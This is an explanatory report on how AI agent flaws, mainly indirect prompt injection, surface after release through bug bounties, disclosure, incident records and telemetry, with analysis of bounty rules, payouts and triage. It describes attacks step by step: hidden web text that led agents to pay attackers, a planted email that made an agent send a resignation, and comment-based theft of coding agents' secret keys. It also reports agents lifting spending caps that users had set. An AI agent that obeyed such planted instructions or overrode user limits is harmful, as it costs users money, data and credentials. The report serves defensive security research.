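# Finding AI agent vulnerabilities after release through bug bounties, disclosure, incident reports and usage data

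## How agents are attacked and how flaws come to light

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, email, a code shell or a payment account. Besides answering with text as a chatbot does, an agent may open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and buy things. One example is the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI released in October 2025. In that mode, the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

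Much of the text that an agent reads comes from strangers. This exposes it to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in a page, email or file makes an agent follow the attacker instead of its user. A company cannot list every form of the attack in advance. OpenAI says its agent may encounter hostile text in attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. Companies therefore learn of some attacks only after release, from outside researchers, victims and their own usage records. Makers of ordinary software have established routines for this work, but the routines don't fully suit agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the large AI labs' industry body, says that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed with agents' security problems in mind.

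### One attack, step by step

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, documents a payment scam on the open web that contains every stage of an injection.

1. A user asks a coding agent to get a program working, and the task leads the agent to look for a Python library called requests-secure-v2.
2. The agent searches the web. The attacker has filled a fake documentation site with keywords so that it ranks near the top of the results, and the agent opens it.
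3. The page contains text that the attacker has positioned off-screen, where a person will not see it, and a block of metadata in a format meant for search engines. Both present a $3 developer licence as the cure for an error message. The agent takes in this text together with the rest of the page.
4. The agent calls its payment tool, either through a card checkout link or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet.
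5. The site displays a made-up licence key, and the purchase looks complete.

The attacker broke into nothing. The browser fetched a page and the payment tool made a payment, as their developers intended.

Zscaler built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it against the site with 26 different language models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money, and Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the largest possible loss. A product that asks its user to confirm each purchase might have done better. A spending cap might not have held, since nine of ten frontier models in a test by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers lifted the caps users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

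Instructions planted in content that an agent reads can also make it send out private data. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward tax documents to an outside address. OpenAI also demonstrated an attack using a planted email that contained an instruction to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation instead.

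Attackers can plant text in bank payments as well as in web pages and emails. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which the attacker sent a customer of the Dutch bank Bunq two cents and wrote the instruction in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description with the other transaction data and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for the firm that sold Bunq the protection, so their account is also an advertisement, but the attack works the same way as the others.

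### Why this is not an ordinary coding error

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison security engineers often make between the two attacks is misleading. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

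A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and predicts the next token from all of them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls the result an authority mismatch, because a page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not to set the user's task, and the agent may fail to distinguish the two. Developers can mark outside text with tags or train the model to give it less weight. David C sees these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

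An agent's behaviour also varies between runs because most models pick their words with some randomness, so the same page can hijack one run and leave the next untouched. Small changes in wording matter a great deal. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study from Gyeongsang National University in South Korea, reports success rates from 0 to 100% for different phrasings of a single attack. A vendor who tries a reported attack once and sees nothing happen therefore has little evidence that the agent is safe from it. Fixes often lower the success rate without bringing it to zero.

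An engineer usually can't point to one faulty line either, because the weakness comes from the model, the way the product assembles text for it, and the tools it can reach, all acting together. Some flaws, however, are partly conventional. In November 2026 Amazon published a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding agent, through which crafted content could run commands in a subscriber's development environment. Amazon filed it under both ordinary command injection and *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. It noted that the attack worked in combination with certain models. Engineers can fix the conventional part of such a flaw by closing the path from the model's output to the command line, but this leaves the model as easy to confuse as before.

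### Jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and incidents

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to break its content rules, for example to produce text that the developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is instead a third party who may never touch the product, and the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) bases its definition on this third-party role. Usage varies, though. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, applies "jailbreak methods" to wording tricks that help a planted instruction get past an agent's safeguards.

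A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. A payment scam reported by Zscaler shows how easily the two can be confused. The sites and the criminals were real, and four models paid in a sandbox, but Zscaler identified no agent that had lost real money. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler thought they might come from earlier attacks. Nevertheless, the entry for the case in a public incident monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that refers to "financial losses".

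Ordinary software security has the same problem. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined thousands of flaws that at least one source had recorded as exploited. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were only the dates when someone published attack code. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

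Counts of planted text need the same caution. In April 2026 Google described a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most of what it found was pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42 was more concerned in its March 2026 report. It had detected pages that sought unauthorised transactions, and it concluded that attackers were actively using the technique. Both studies counted planted text on web pages but could not count the agents that followed it.

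### The normal life of a software flaw

An ordinary flaw is usually handled through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, which confirms it, then prepares and tests a fix. A CVE record gives the flaw a unique public number, and the vendor issues a security advisory that lists the affected versions and what users should do. Users then install the fix. These steps follow the phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between researchers and vendors, with the CVE record and the advisory spelled out. CERT/CC adds that the phases sometimes occur out of order or repeat, for instance when several vendors each have to confirm the same report.

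### Four ways a lab finds out

After launch, a lab learns of attacks on its agents through four main channels, and they differ in who notices first.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. With a bounty, an outside researcher finds the flaw first, generally by building an attack and trying it. OpenAI pays for prompt injections when the researcher shows a realistic way for the attack to expose user data.

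Researchers and ordinary users also report flaws without pay, but the reporting route is then less certain. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre of MIT, a lead author of a proposal for better reporting, says finders commonly either email the developer and hear nothing back or post the flaw on social media. Outsiders found serious flaws in Atlas, including a prompt injection technique, within days of its release, ITPro reported. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

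The victim, or a bank or journalist the victim has told, is usually the first to notice the flaws that surface through incident records. By then the money or data is gone. The lab may hear of the event at the same time as everyone else, from an account as unreliable as the OECD summary.

Telemetry means records of how a deployed product is used, including prompts, tool calls and detector alerts. It is the only channel through which the lab can be the first to notice a problem, sometimes before any harm is done. Attackers have to refine their text, and David C points out that the failed tool calls they cause while doing so can expose them. OpenAI likewise expects its monitors to catch some people testing injections on its platform before they use them elsewhere. But much of the evidence is outside a lab's own records. Unit 42 found its examples in a network security company's data, and a lab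 whose agent never visited the pages containing them would have had no record of them.

Labs also keep searching for flaws in-house after release. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI shipped an update in response in December 2025. This result supports in-house testing, but outsiders had found flaws in Atlas within days of its launch, which shows that testing before launch had left gaps.

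### Five dates and the exposure window

The table lists five dates that are enough to place any of these discoveries in time, with the Kiro Web flaw as an example.

| Date | Meaning | Kiro Web |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Users receive a product that contains the weakness | 18 May 2026, the first affected version |
| First discovery | Anyone, researcher or criminal, finds the weakness | Not published |
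| Vendor informed | The vendor learns of it through any channel | Not published |
| Fix ready | The vendor has a working remedy | By about 30 October 2026 |
| Users protected | The remedy is in place for users | About 30 October 2026 |

The exposure window runs from when an attack becomes possible until users are protected from it, which is from the first date to the fifth. If a later update introduces the weakness, the window opens with that update. For Kiro Web, the window lasted about 165 days. Publication is separate from the five dates, and Amazon's public record, which CWE lists, came out on 25 November, almost four weeks after the window closed. The record shows no known exploitation. Customers had nothing to install because Amazon runs the service and changed it for everyone. When people install software themselves, weeks or months may separate the fourth date from the fifth.

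The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote about a "window of exposure" in *Crypto-Gram* in 2000 (Schneier, 2000), and a year later he pictured it as the area under a graph of danger against time (*Crypto-Gram*, 2001). The level of danger matters as much as how long it lasts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average, and their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. Two windows of equal length can therefore cause users very different losses, so a release decision depends on the expected loss during the window.

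Outsiders seldom know when a flaw was first found or when the vendor learned of it, because criminals who find a flaw first have no reason to announce it and vendors rarely publish the date they heard. Among 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date the disclosure of 98% and a fix for 15.7%. They found no published date for when the vendor was informed of any of them, so outsiders can't use such records to work out how long a vendor took to act on a report.

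With agents, the fifth date is uncertain. A lab can switch every user of a hosted agent to a new model at once, but if the new model still follows the planted text one time in twenty, users are only partly protected. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's chief information security officer called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejects the idea that a company can solve it and move on. The five dates therefore apply separately to each attack path, such as the off-screen licence notice or the two-cent transfer, and a single product may have several windows open at once.

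## Setting the scope and price of a bug bounty for agents

A bug bounty can shorten the exposure window only for attacks that its rules cover. Researchers who live on rewards look for the attacks a company pays for, and someone who finds an attack outside the rules may publish it, report it without payment or forget about it. A company setting up a bounty for an agent therefore has to decide which products and harms qualify, what proof it wants, how much to pay, and whether to open the bounty to everyone or only to researchers it has chosen.

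### Products and harms

OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security bugs. OpenAI asked researchers to report problems with its models' behaviour through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

That argument is weaker for agents. A forwarded tax document or an unwanted payment is a definite harm with an identifiable cause, even though prompt injection also has no single faulty line of code. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme, for flaws that could cause real harm without meeting the usual criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and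 makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. It also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website, and of other potentially harmful actions if the report shows plausible and material harm. The targets include the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, according to Quinn.

Agents often act through third-party services, which complicates testing. OpenAI's bug bounty covers risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but testers must obey the terms of service of any third party involved. A researcher may therefore have OpenAI's permission to attack an agent but not permission to use the shop or mail service needed to demonstrate the harm.

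Jailbreaks are outside the programme. Google made the same choice in 2023, and Brown and Jaycox (2024) give three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and its staff could not easily tell when two jailbreaks were the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model. The first reason doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, which has a victim other than the person who wrote the prompt, but the other two do. Two planted emails with different wording may exploit the same weakness. A company that treats every wording as new could pay for that weakness indefinitely, while one that treats them all as duplicates would soon pay nobody, especially if, like Google (2023), it gives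 no reward for issues it already knows about.

Both companies study jailbreaks by other means. OpenAI runs private campaigns, which researchers apply to join, on particular harms such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Google said in 2024 that it would give selected researchers grants to explore jailbreaks. A grant pays for the work whether or not it finds a flaw, so it suits questions where people have not yet agreed what counts as a flaw. According to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI also has a grant programme for security research, which funded 28 projects in two years from more than a thousand applications, with prompt injection among the subjects.

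### Whether Google pays for prompt injection

In October 2025, Google moved its AI rewards into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Press accounts conflict on whether the program covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The Hacker News (2025) listed them as eligible for rewards, while SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that they were out of scope.

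Google's rules classify attacks by their effect on the victim, regardless of technique. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes among the qualifying bugs a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Both are prompt injections. Google excludes objectionable content. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct those complaints to the feedback tool inside each product, which records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need. An injection therefore qualifies if it changes a victim's account or leaks private data, but not if it only makes the model write something offensive. SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks fits this reading, since it includes unauthorised changes to a victim's data and leaks of sensitive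 information.

GitHub, a code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, generally excludes from its bug bounty prompt injection through content that the user chose to feed to an AI tool. It considers trusting that content the user's responsibility, like copying a stranger's code and running it. The comparison fits agents poorly, because a person who asks an agent to sort this week's bug reports has not read them or decided to trust the people who wrote them. GitHub does want to hear about attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content, and vendors have paid bounties for hijacks of coding agents working on GitHub. But a researcher who reads the exclusion before starting might reasonably choose another target.

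### Prices and the rules side by side

Quinn reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for flaws in the company's agentic products. OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws, and it raised those rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports base awards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Exceptional critical findings can earn a base award of up to $100,000, and bonuses for report quality and the researcher's record can bring the total to $172,000.

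The base award for a critical security flaw can thus be four times the most that OpenAI offered for a hijacked agent. The difference may be justified because a server flaw may expose every account at once, whereas a planted email hijacks only the agents that read it. Hijacks may also be easier to find, in which case a smaller reward would attract enough reports. But a customer who loses money to a hijack is harmed as much as one who loses the same amount to a conventional flaw. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so some hijacks may be paid on the higher scale.

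Google's top base award is $20,000. It is for reporting what Google calls rogue actions, attacks that change a victim's account or data, in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps. Reporting the same kind of attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both groups and $10,000 in Google's other AI products. The $30,000 in OODA Loop's headline presumably includes bonuses.

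| Programme | Agent attacks that qualify | Proof | Top reward | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Planted text that causes a harmful action or a data leak; no jailbreaks | Works at least 50% of the time | $7,500 for agentic products at launch | Public, with private campaigns on some jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws, including access beyond a user's permissions | A good report with a reliable demonstration earns more | $30,000 for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
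| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Changes to a victim's account or data, and data leaks; no complaints about content | Enough detail for staff to reproduce the attack | $20,000 before bonuses | Public, with some invitation-only events |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Bypasses of a security control; no injection through content the user chose to supply | A working demonstration of real impact | $10,000 in the public tier, $30,000 or more in the VIP tier | Public, with a limit on newcomers' reports; VIP tier by invitation |

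GitHub runs its own bounty, so its row does not describe the rules for Microsoft's other products. Anthropic relied on more tightly controlled safety tests before opening its first public bounty in 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies.

Hunters consider their odds of being paid as well as the maximum reward. In the first year of Google's AI rewards, about one report in six led a product team to make a change. A hunter with similar odds of being paid could expect at most $1,250 on average from a report with a $7,500 maximum, before accounting for their time. A company can therefore attract more work by raising its rewards or by clarifying what it will accept.

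Timing also affects the incentive to report. OpenAI's short campaigns will have separate bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. Users are exposed to a new feature's flaws from launch day, when neither they nor the company know much about the possible attacks, so an early report can protect people for longer than a late one. OpenAI also applied its new rates to reports still awaiting a decision, and promised to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. If researchers come to expect such treatment, they have less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher bounty.

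### Requiring an attack to work half the time

OpenAI's 50% rule is less precise than it looks, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many runs a researcher must make. Whether a finding meets the rule depends heavily on that number.

Suppose an attack succeeds in six runs out of ten. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 88% for its true success rate, so ten runs are too few to show whether that rate is above 50%. If OpenAI's staff accepted every attack that succeeded at least five times in ten, they would wrongly reject about one in six attacks with a true success rate of 60% and accept more than a third of those with a true rate of 40%. Even 60 successes in 100 runs give an interval from just under 50% to about 70%.

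The calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Brown and Jaycox found that closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and that an issue may disappear and come back as Google adjusts a model. A researcher may therefore honestly measure a 60% success rate on Monday even if the company measures 30% on Thursday.

A more serious objection is that OpenAI's threshold depends only on an attack's success rate, not on how many agents will encounter it. The expected number of victims is the success rate multiplied by the number of agents exposed. An attack that works 5% of the time is far below the threshold, but if 2,000 agents read the page containing it, about 100 will be hijacked. That is more than three times the roughly 30 victims of an attack that meets the threshold by working 60% of the time, but is on a page only 50 agents read.

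Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each planted email has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of fourteen works is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The wording in a report is also seldom the best an attacker could devise. Because small changes in phrasing matter so much, a version that fails OpenAI's test may be a few edits away from one that passes.

Vendors still have good reasons to want a threshold. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff try a reported attack and nothing happens, the staff can't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack "just happens about once every hundred times". They would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that rare succeed at least once, but only five for an attack that works half the time.

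Fixes are also harder to check for attacks that rarely succeed. An engineer needs about 55 runs before a change and 55 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 50% to 25% at the usual significance level. Detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 runs before and 900 after. A success-rate threshold also helps guard against careless or dishonest reports, since someone could run a worthless attack a hundred times and submit a video of the one success.

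Automation weakens the cost argument, because a company can run an attack hundreds of times in a sandbox unattended. OpenAI already trains a model to attack its own browser agent. The 50% rule is a defensible way to decide which reports staff look at first, but a poor measure of danger. OpenAI says it may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case, but it wants those reports to offer "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a prompt injection seldom has.

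A better rule would be for researchers to report every attempt, including failures. The company could then estimate how often the attack works and base the reward on that rate, the number of agents likely to read the attack text, and how much an attacker could gain. This way, an attack that makes an agent pay a stranger one time in twenty could earn a larger reward than one that reliably renames a calendar entry.

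### Open to everyone or by invitation

On a rough comparison, Google paid far more per report at an invitation-only event than in its open programme. In the first year of its AI rewards, researchers sent more than 140 reports and earned a little over $50,000, or about $350 per report. In April 2025 Google held an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. The event seems to account for most of the $430,000 that Google had paid for AI flaws by October 2025.

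Invitations alone can't explain the sixteenfold difference. Google chose people with a record of good work, and by the time of the event researchers had had more than a year to learn about these systems. Google may also have paid more generously there. Its invitation-only events on other subjects paid similar or larger amounts per report, from about $4,900 in Las Vegas to about $12,300 at a cloud event in California. Payouts for AI flaws were therefore not unusually low once experienced hunters had set aside time to look for them.

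Prompt injections are written in ordinary language, so a person with no security background can stumble on one while planning a holiday or reading a suspicious email. A company that invites only chosen experts to its bug bounty will miss reports from such people, while criminals will look for flaws regardless. OpenAI and Google both combine a public programme with private work, so newcomers have somewhere to report and specialists can work on subjects the company doesn't want to open to everyone.

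### Reports written with AI

Public programmes have become more expensive to run since language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Staff must read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before rejecting it. GitHub reported a sharp increase in submissions that had no working demonstration, described attack scenarios that turned out not to work, or covered findings its rules already excluded.

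GitHub has no objection to researchers using AI, and its own security teams use it. It asks them to check the output first and to show what an attacker could actually achieve. Minor findings that lead to a change in code or documentation now earn GitHub merchandise instead of money. In July 2026 it went further and split the programme in two. GitHub (2026) set these rewards for reports made from 27 July:

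| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Hale (2026) notes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub's VIP researchers earn three to four times as much per report as other researchers. Researchers qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. People without an established record on HackerOne may make up to four submissions while they build one.

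GitHub's change raised rewards for researchers with a proven record and lowered them for everyone else. Public rewards fell by at least half at every severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding that had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more now earns a newcomer $10,000, though it also qualifies them for the higher scale. GitHub's limit on submissions should reduce the number of worthless reports, but it may also turn away someone who has a single good finding and little interest in a career as a bounty hunter.

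Google has tried several remedies. For its Android and Chrome programmes, it now prefers short reports that contain little beyond a way to reproduce the bug, because its own tools can write the explanation, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. On 1 October 2026 it paused reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause does not apply to its separate AI programme. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used open-source software, has also paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

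Researchers have kept submitting valid reports despite the invalid ones. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, told Zorz (2026) in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts to researchers in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier, and that they rose faster in the third quarter. She also said that the number of programmes accepting reports on AI products doubled in two years, while valid reports of flaws in those products rose by 222%. HackerOne earns its money from bounties and has an interest in showing that they work, but these figures suggest that researchers are still finding real flaws.

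A rise of 222% means valid reports more than tripled. If both figures cover the same two years, the number per programme grew by about 60%, and the rest of the increase came from more programmes being run. Neither figure shows what share of submissions were valid. If invalid reports grew tenfold while valid ones tripled, that share would fall sharply, and the people who sort the reports would have far more work.

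Requiring a working demonstration may filter out fewer reports for agents than for ordinary software. The attack is text, so a language model can write and try hundreds of variants, and some will succeed by luck. A researcher who submits only a lucky run can technically meet the requirement, which is another reason to ask for the total number of attempts. Sprague expects routine findings to lose value as tools get better at producing them, and 68% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

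### What bounty figures can show

A report that the vendor has reproduced proves that a weakness existed in a particular version of the product. The total number of reports is much harder to interpret, because it depends on the bounty's rules and rewards as well as on the software. The number of new product flaws accepted through Google's open-source bounty fell to zero on 1 October 2026 because the rules changed, not because the code became safer. If GitHub receives fewer reports after July 2026, the cause may be better security, lower rewards or the limit on newcomers.

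A low count may therefore mean that there are few flaws or that few people are looking for them. The Tokyo event produced half as many reports as Google's open programme had received in its first year, and nothing suggests that Google's products had become worse. Companies also rarely publish the reports they reject, so outsiders can't tell how many were nonsense, how many described attacks that worked 20% of the time, and how many described a real harm that the rules excluded.

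An unclaimed reward can be better evidence of security than a low count of reported vulnerabilities. If a company offers $100,000 for a particular attack, many capable people try, and nobody collects, the attack is probably hard to find. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing how many people tried and for how long. It also assumes that they trusted the company to pay and that no criminal was offering more.

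Duplicate reports can help estimate how many flaws remain, using the same method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an agent and a second team, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are already on the first team's list. The first team found two thirds of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it found about two thirds of all the flaws. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

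The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Both assumptions are doubtful when hunters use similar AI tools. Sprague points out that models trained on similar data and given the same targets don't necessarily provide different perspectives. Teams using such models would find many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low. For prompt injection, the estimate also depends on when two wordings count as the same flaw. Outsiders can seldom calculate the estimate because it requires duplicate reports, which companies reject and don't publish.

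## Handling a report from receipt to fix

A bounty can bring a company a report, but users stay exposed until the company acts on it. Staff have to read the report, reproduce the attack, decide whether it is a flaw, find out who can fix it, make the fix, test it and tell users. Anthropic, Google and GitHub handled the same attack differently in late 2025 and early 2026.

### One attack on three coding agents

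Security engineer Aonan Guan found the attack, which he named Comment and Control, in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes for security problems. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he then confirmed that it also worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which carry out coding tasks, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three agents work on projects hosted on GitHub.

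The attacker plants instructions in a title, comment or bug report on a project that uses one of these agents. The agent reads the text as part of its job and follows the instructions. It can run commands in an environment that also holds the secret keys it needs for its work, so the instructions can make it collect those keys and post them where the attacker can read them. Posting the text can be enough to start the Claude and Gemini agents. Copilot starts only when a developer assigns it the bug report, but the instructions are hidden when the developer views the page.

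Not every project was at risk, because GitHub by default withholds a project's keys from automated jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Some projects relax that setting, however. Guan demonstrated the attacks himself, and the published accounts name no victims.

Guan published on 15 April 2026. The table draws on his own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, and on The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

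| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report received | October 2025 | Date not published | Date not published |
| First response | Asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue that staff could not reproduce |
| Severity score | 9.3, raised to 9.4 | Not published | Not published |
| Payment | $100 in November 2025 | $1,337, date not published | $500 in March 2026 |
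| Change | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | No immediate change published |
| Explanation | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | None published | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |
| Public advisory | None | None | None |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 on CVSS, a 0 to 10 scale of technical severity, and paid $100 for it. A score of 9.4 counts as critical, but CVSS describes only how much an attacker can do if the attack works. A bounty also depends on what the vendor has committed to securing, and Anthropic had not committed to making this tool withstand prompt injection. Even so, a researcher who receives $100 for a critical finding has little financial reason to look for another. GitHub paid $500, which was no more than it paid for a low-severity flaw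 at the time.

### Receiving and reproducing a report

A genuine report can get lost among worthless AI-written ones, which also reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because of fabricated reports. A few months later, he credited AI-assisted tools with helping to fix more than 100 bugs, according to Resilient Cyber. The Atlantic Council notes that he has also said curl's rate of security reports doubled in a year.

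Good reports can overwhelm a project too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, about 240 times the earlier monthly rate. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Craig-Wood's estimate that about 75% of the reports contained something that needed attention, so a better spam filter would have saved him only about a quarter of the work. Outsiders see this overload as long silences, hasty rejections and paused programmes.

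Guan's reports reached people who could judge them because all three companies had bounty programmes. GitHub's handling went wrong at the next stage, when its staff could not reproduce the attack.

An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so closing a report because no one can reproduce the attack would mean dismissing real attacks. For ordinary software, this is a reasonable ground for closing a report. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* defines an issue that no one can reproduce as not exploitable, and therefore not a security bug, which suits a program that behaves the same way each time.

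GitHub reopened the Copilot report after Guan showed that the program's code contained a filter GitHub had written to keep keys away from the agent's commands. GitHub had evidently meant to prevent this theft, but the attack got past the filter. Evidence about a product's design doesn't depend on whether an attack works in a particular run, so vendors could usefully ask for it alongside a demonstration. They could also record how many times they tried an attack, and on which version, before closing a report. A company that closes a report as impossible to reproduce and later pays for it probably checked too briefly the first time.

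### Flaw or expected behaviour

After confirming that an attack works, staff must decide whether the product is at fault. Vendors often reply that they already know about the problem or that the product is working as intended. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects several such replies. In November 2025 one researcher said Google had marked a data leak in Antigravity, its coding tool, as intended behaviour. Google's public page for the product listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues. Google was working to fix them and would not pay for reports of them. The maker of Cursor, another coding tool, also described a reported key theft as a known issue and advised users to choose their outside connections carefully.

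"Known issue" can mean that engineers are working on a fix or that the company has decided not to fix the problem. Users need to know which, because they might wait a week before using a feature if a fix is coming, but should decide whether to use it at all if not.

To judge whether a reported result is expected behaviour, it is useful to check whether the vendor built something to stop the attack. GitHub had built three defences against key theft in Copilot: the filter, a scanner that looked for keys in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan's attack got past all three. Because GitHub had tried to prevent this result, it is hard to call it expected behaviour. GitHub was more candid in its final reply, where it conceded that the product's design exposed the keys and said it was exploring further restrictions.

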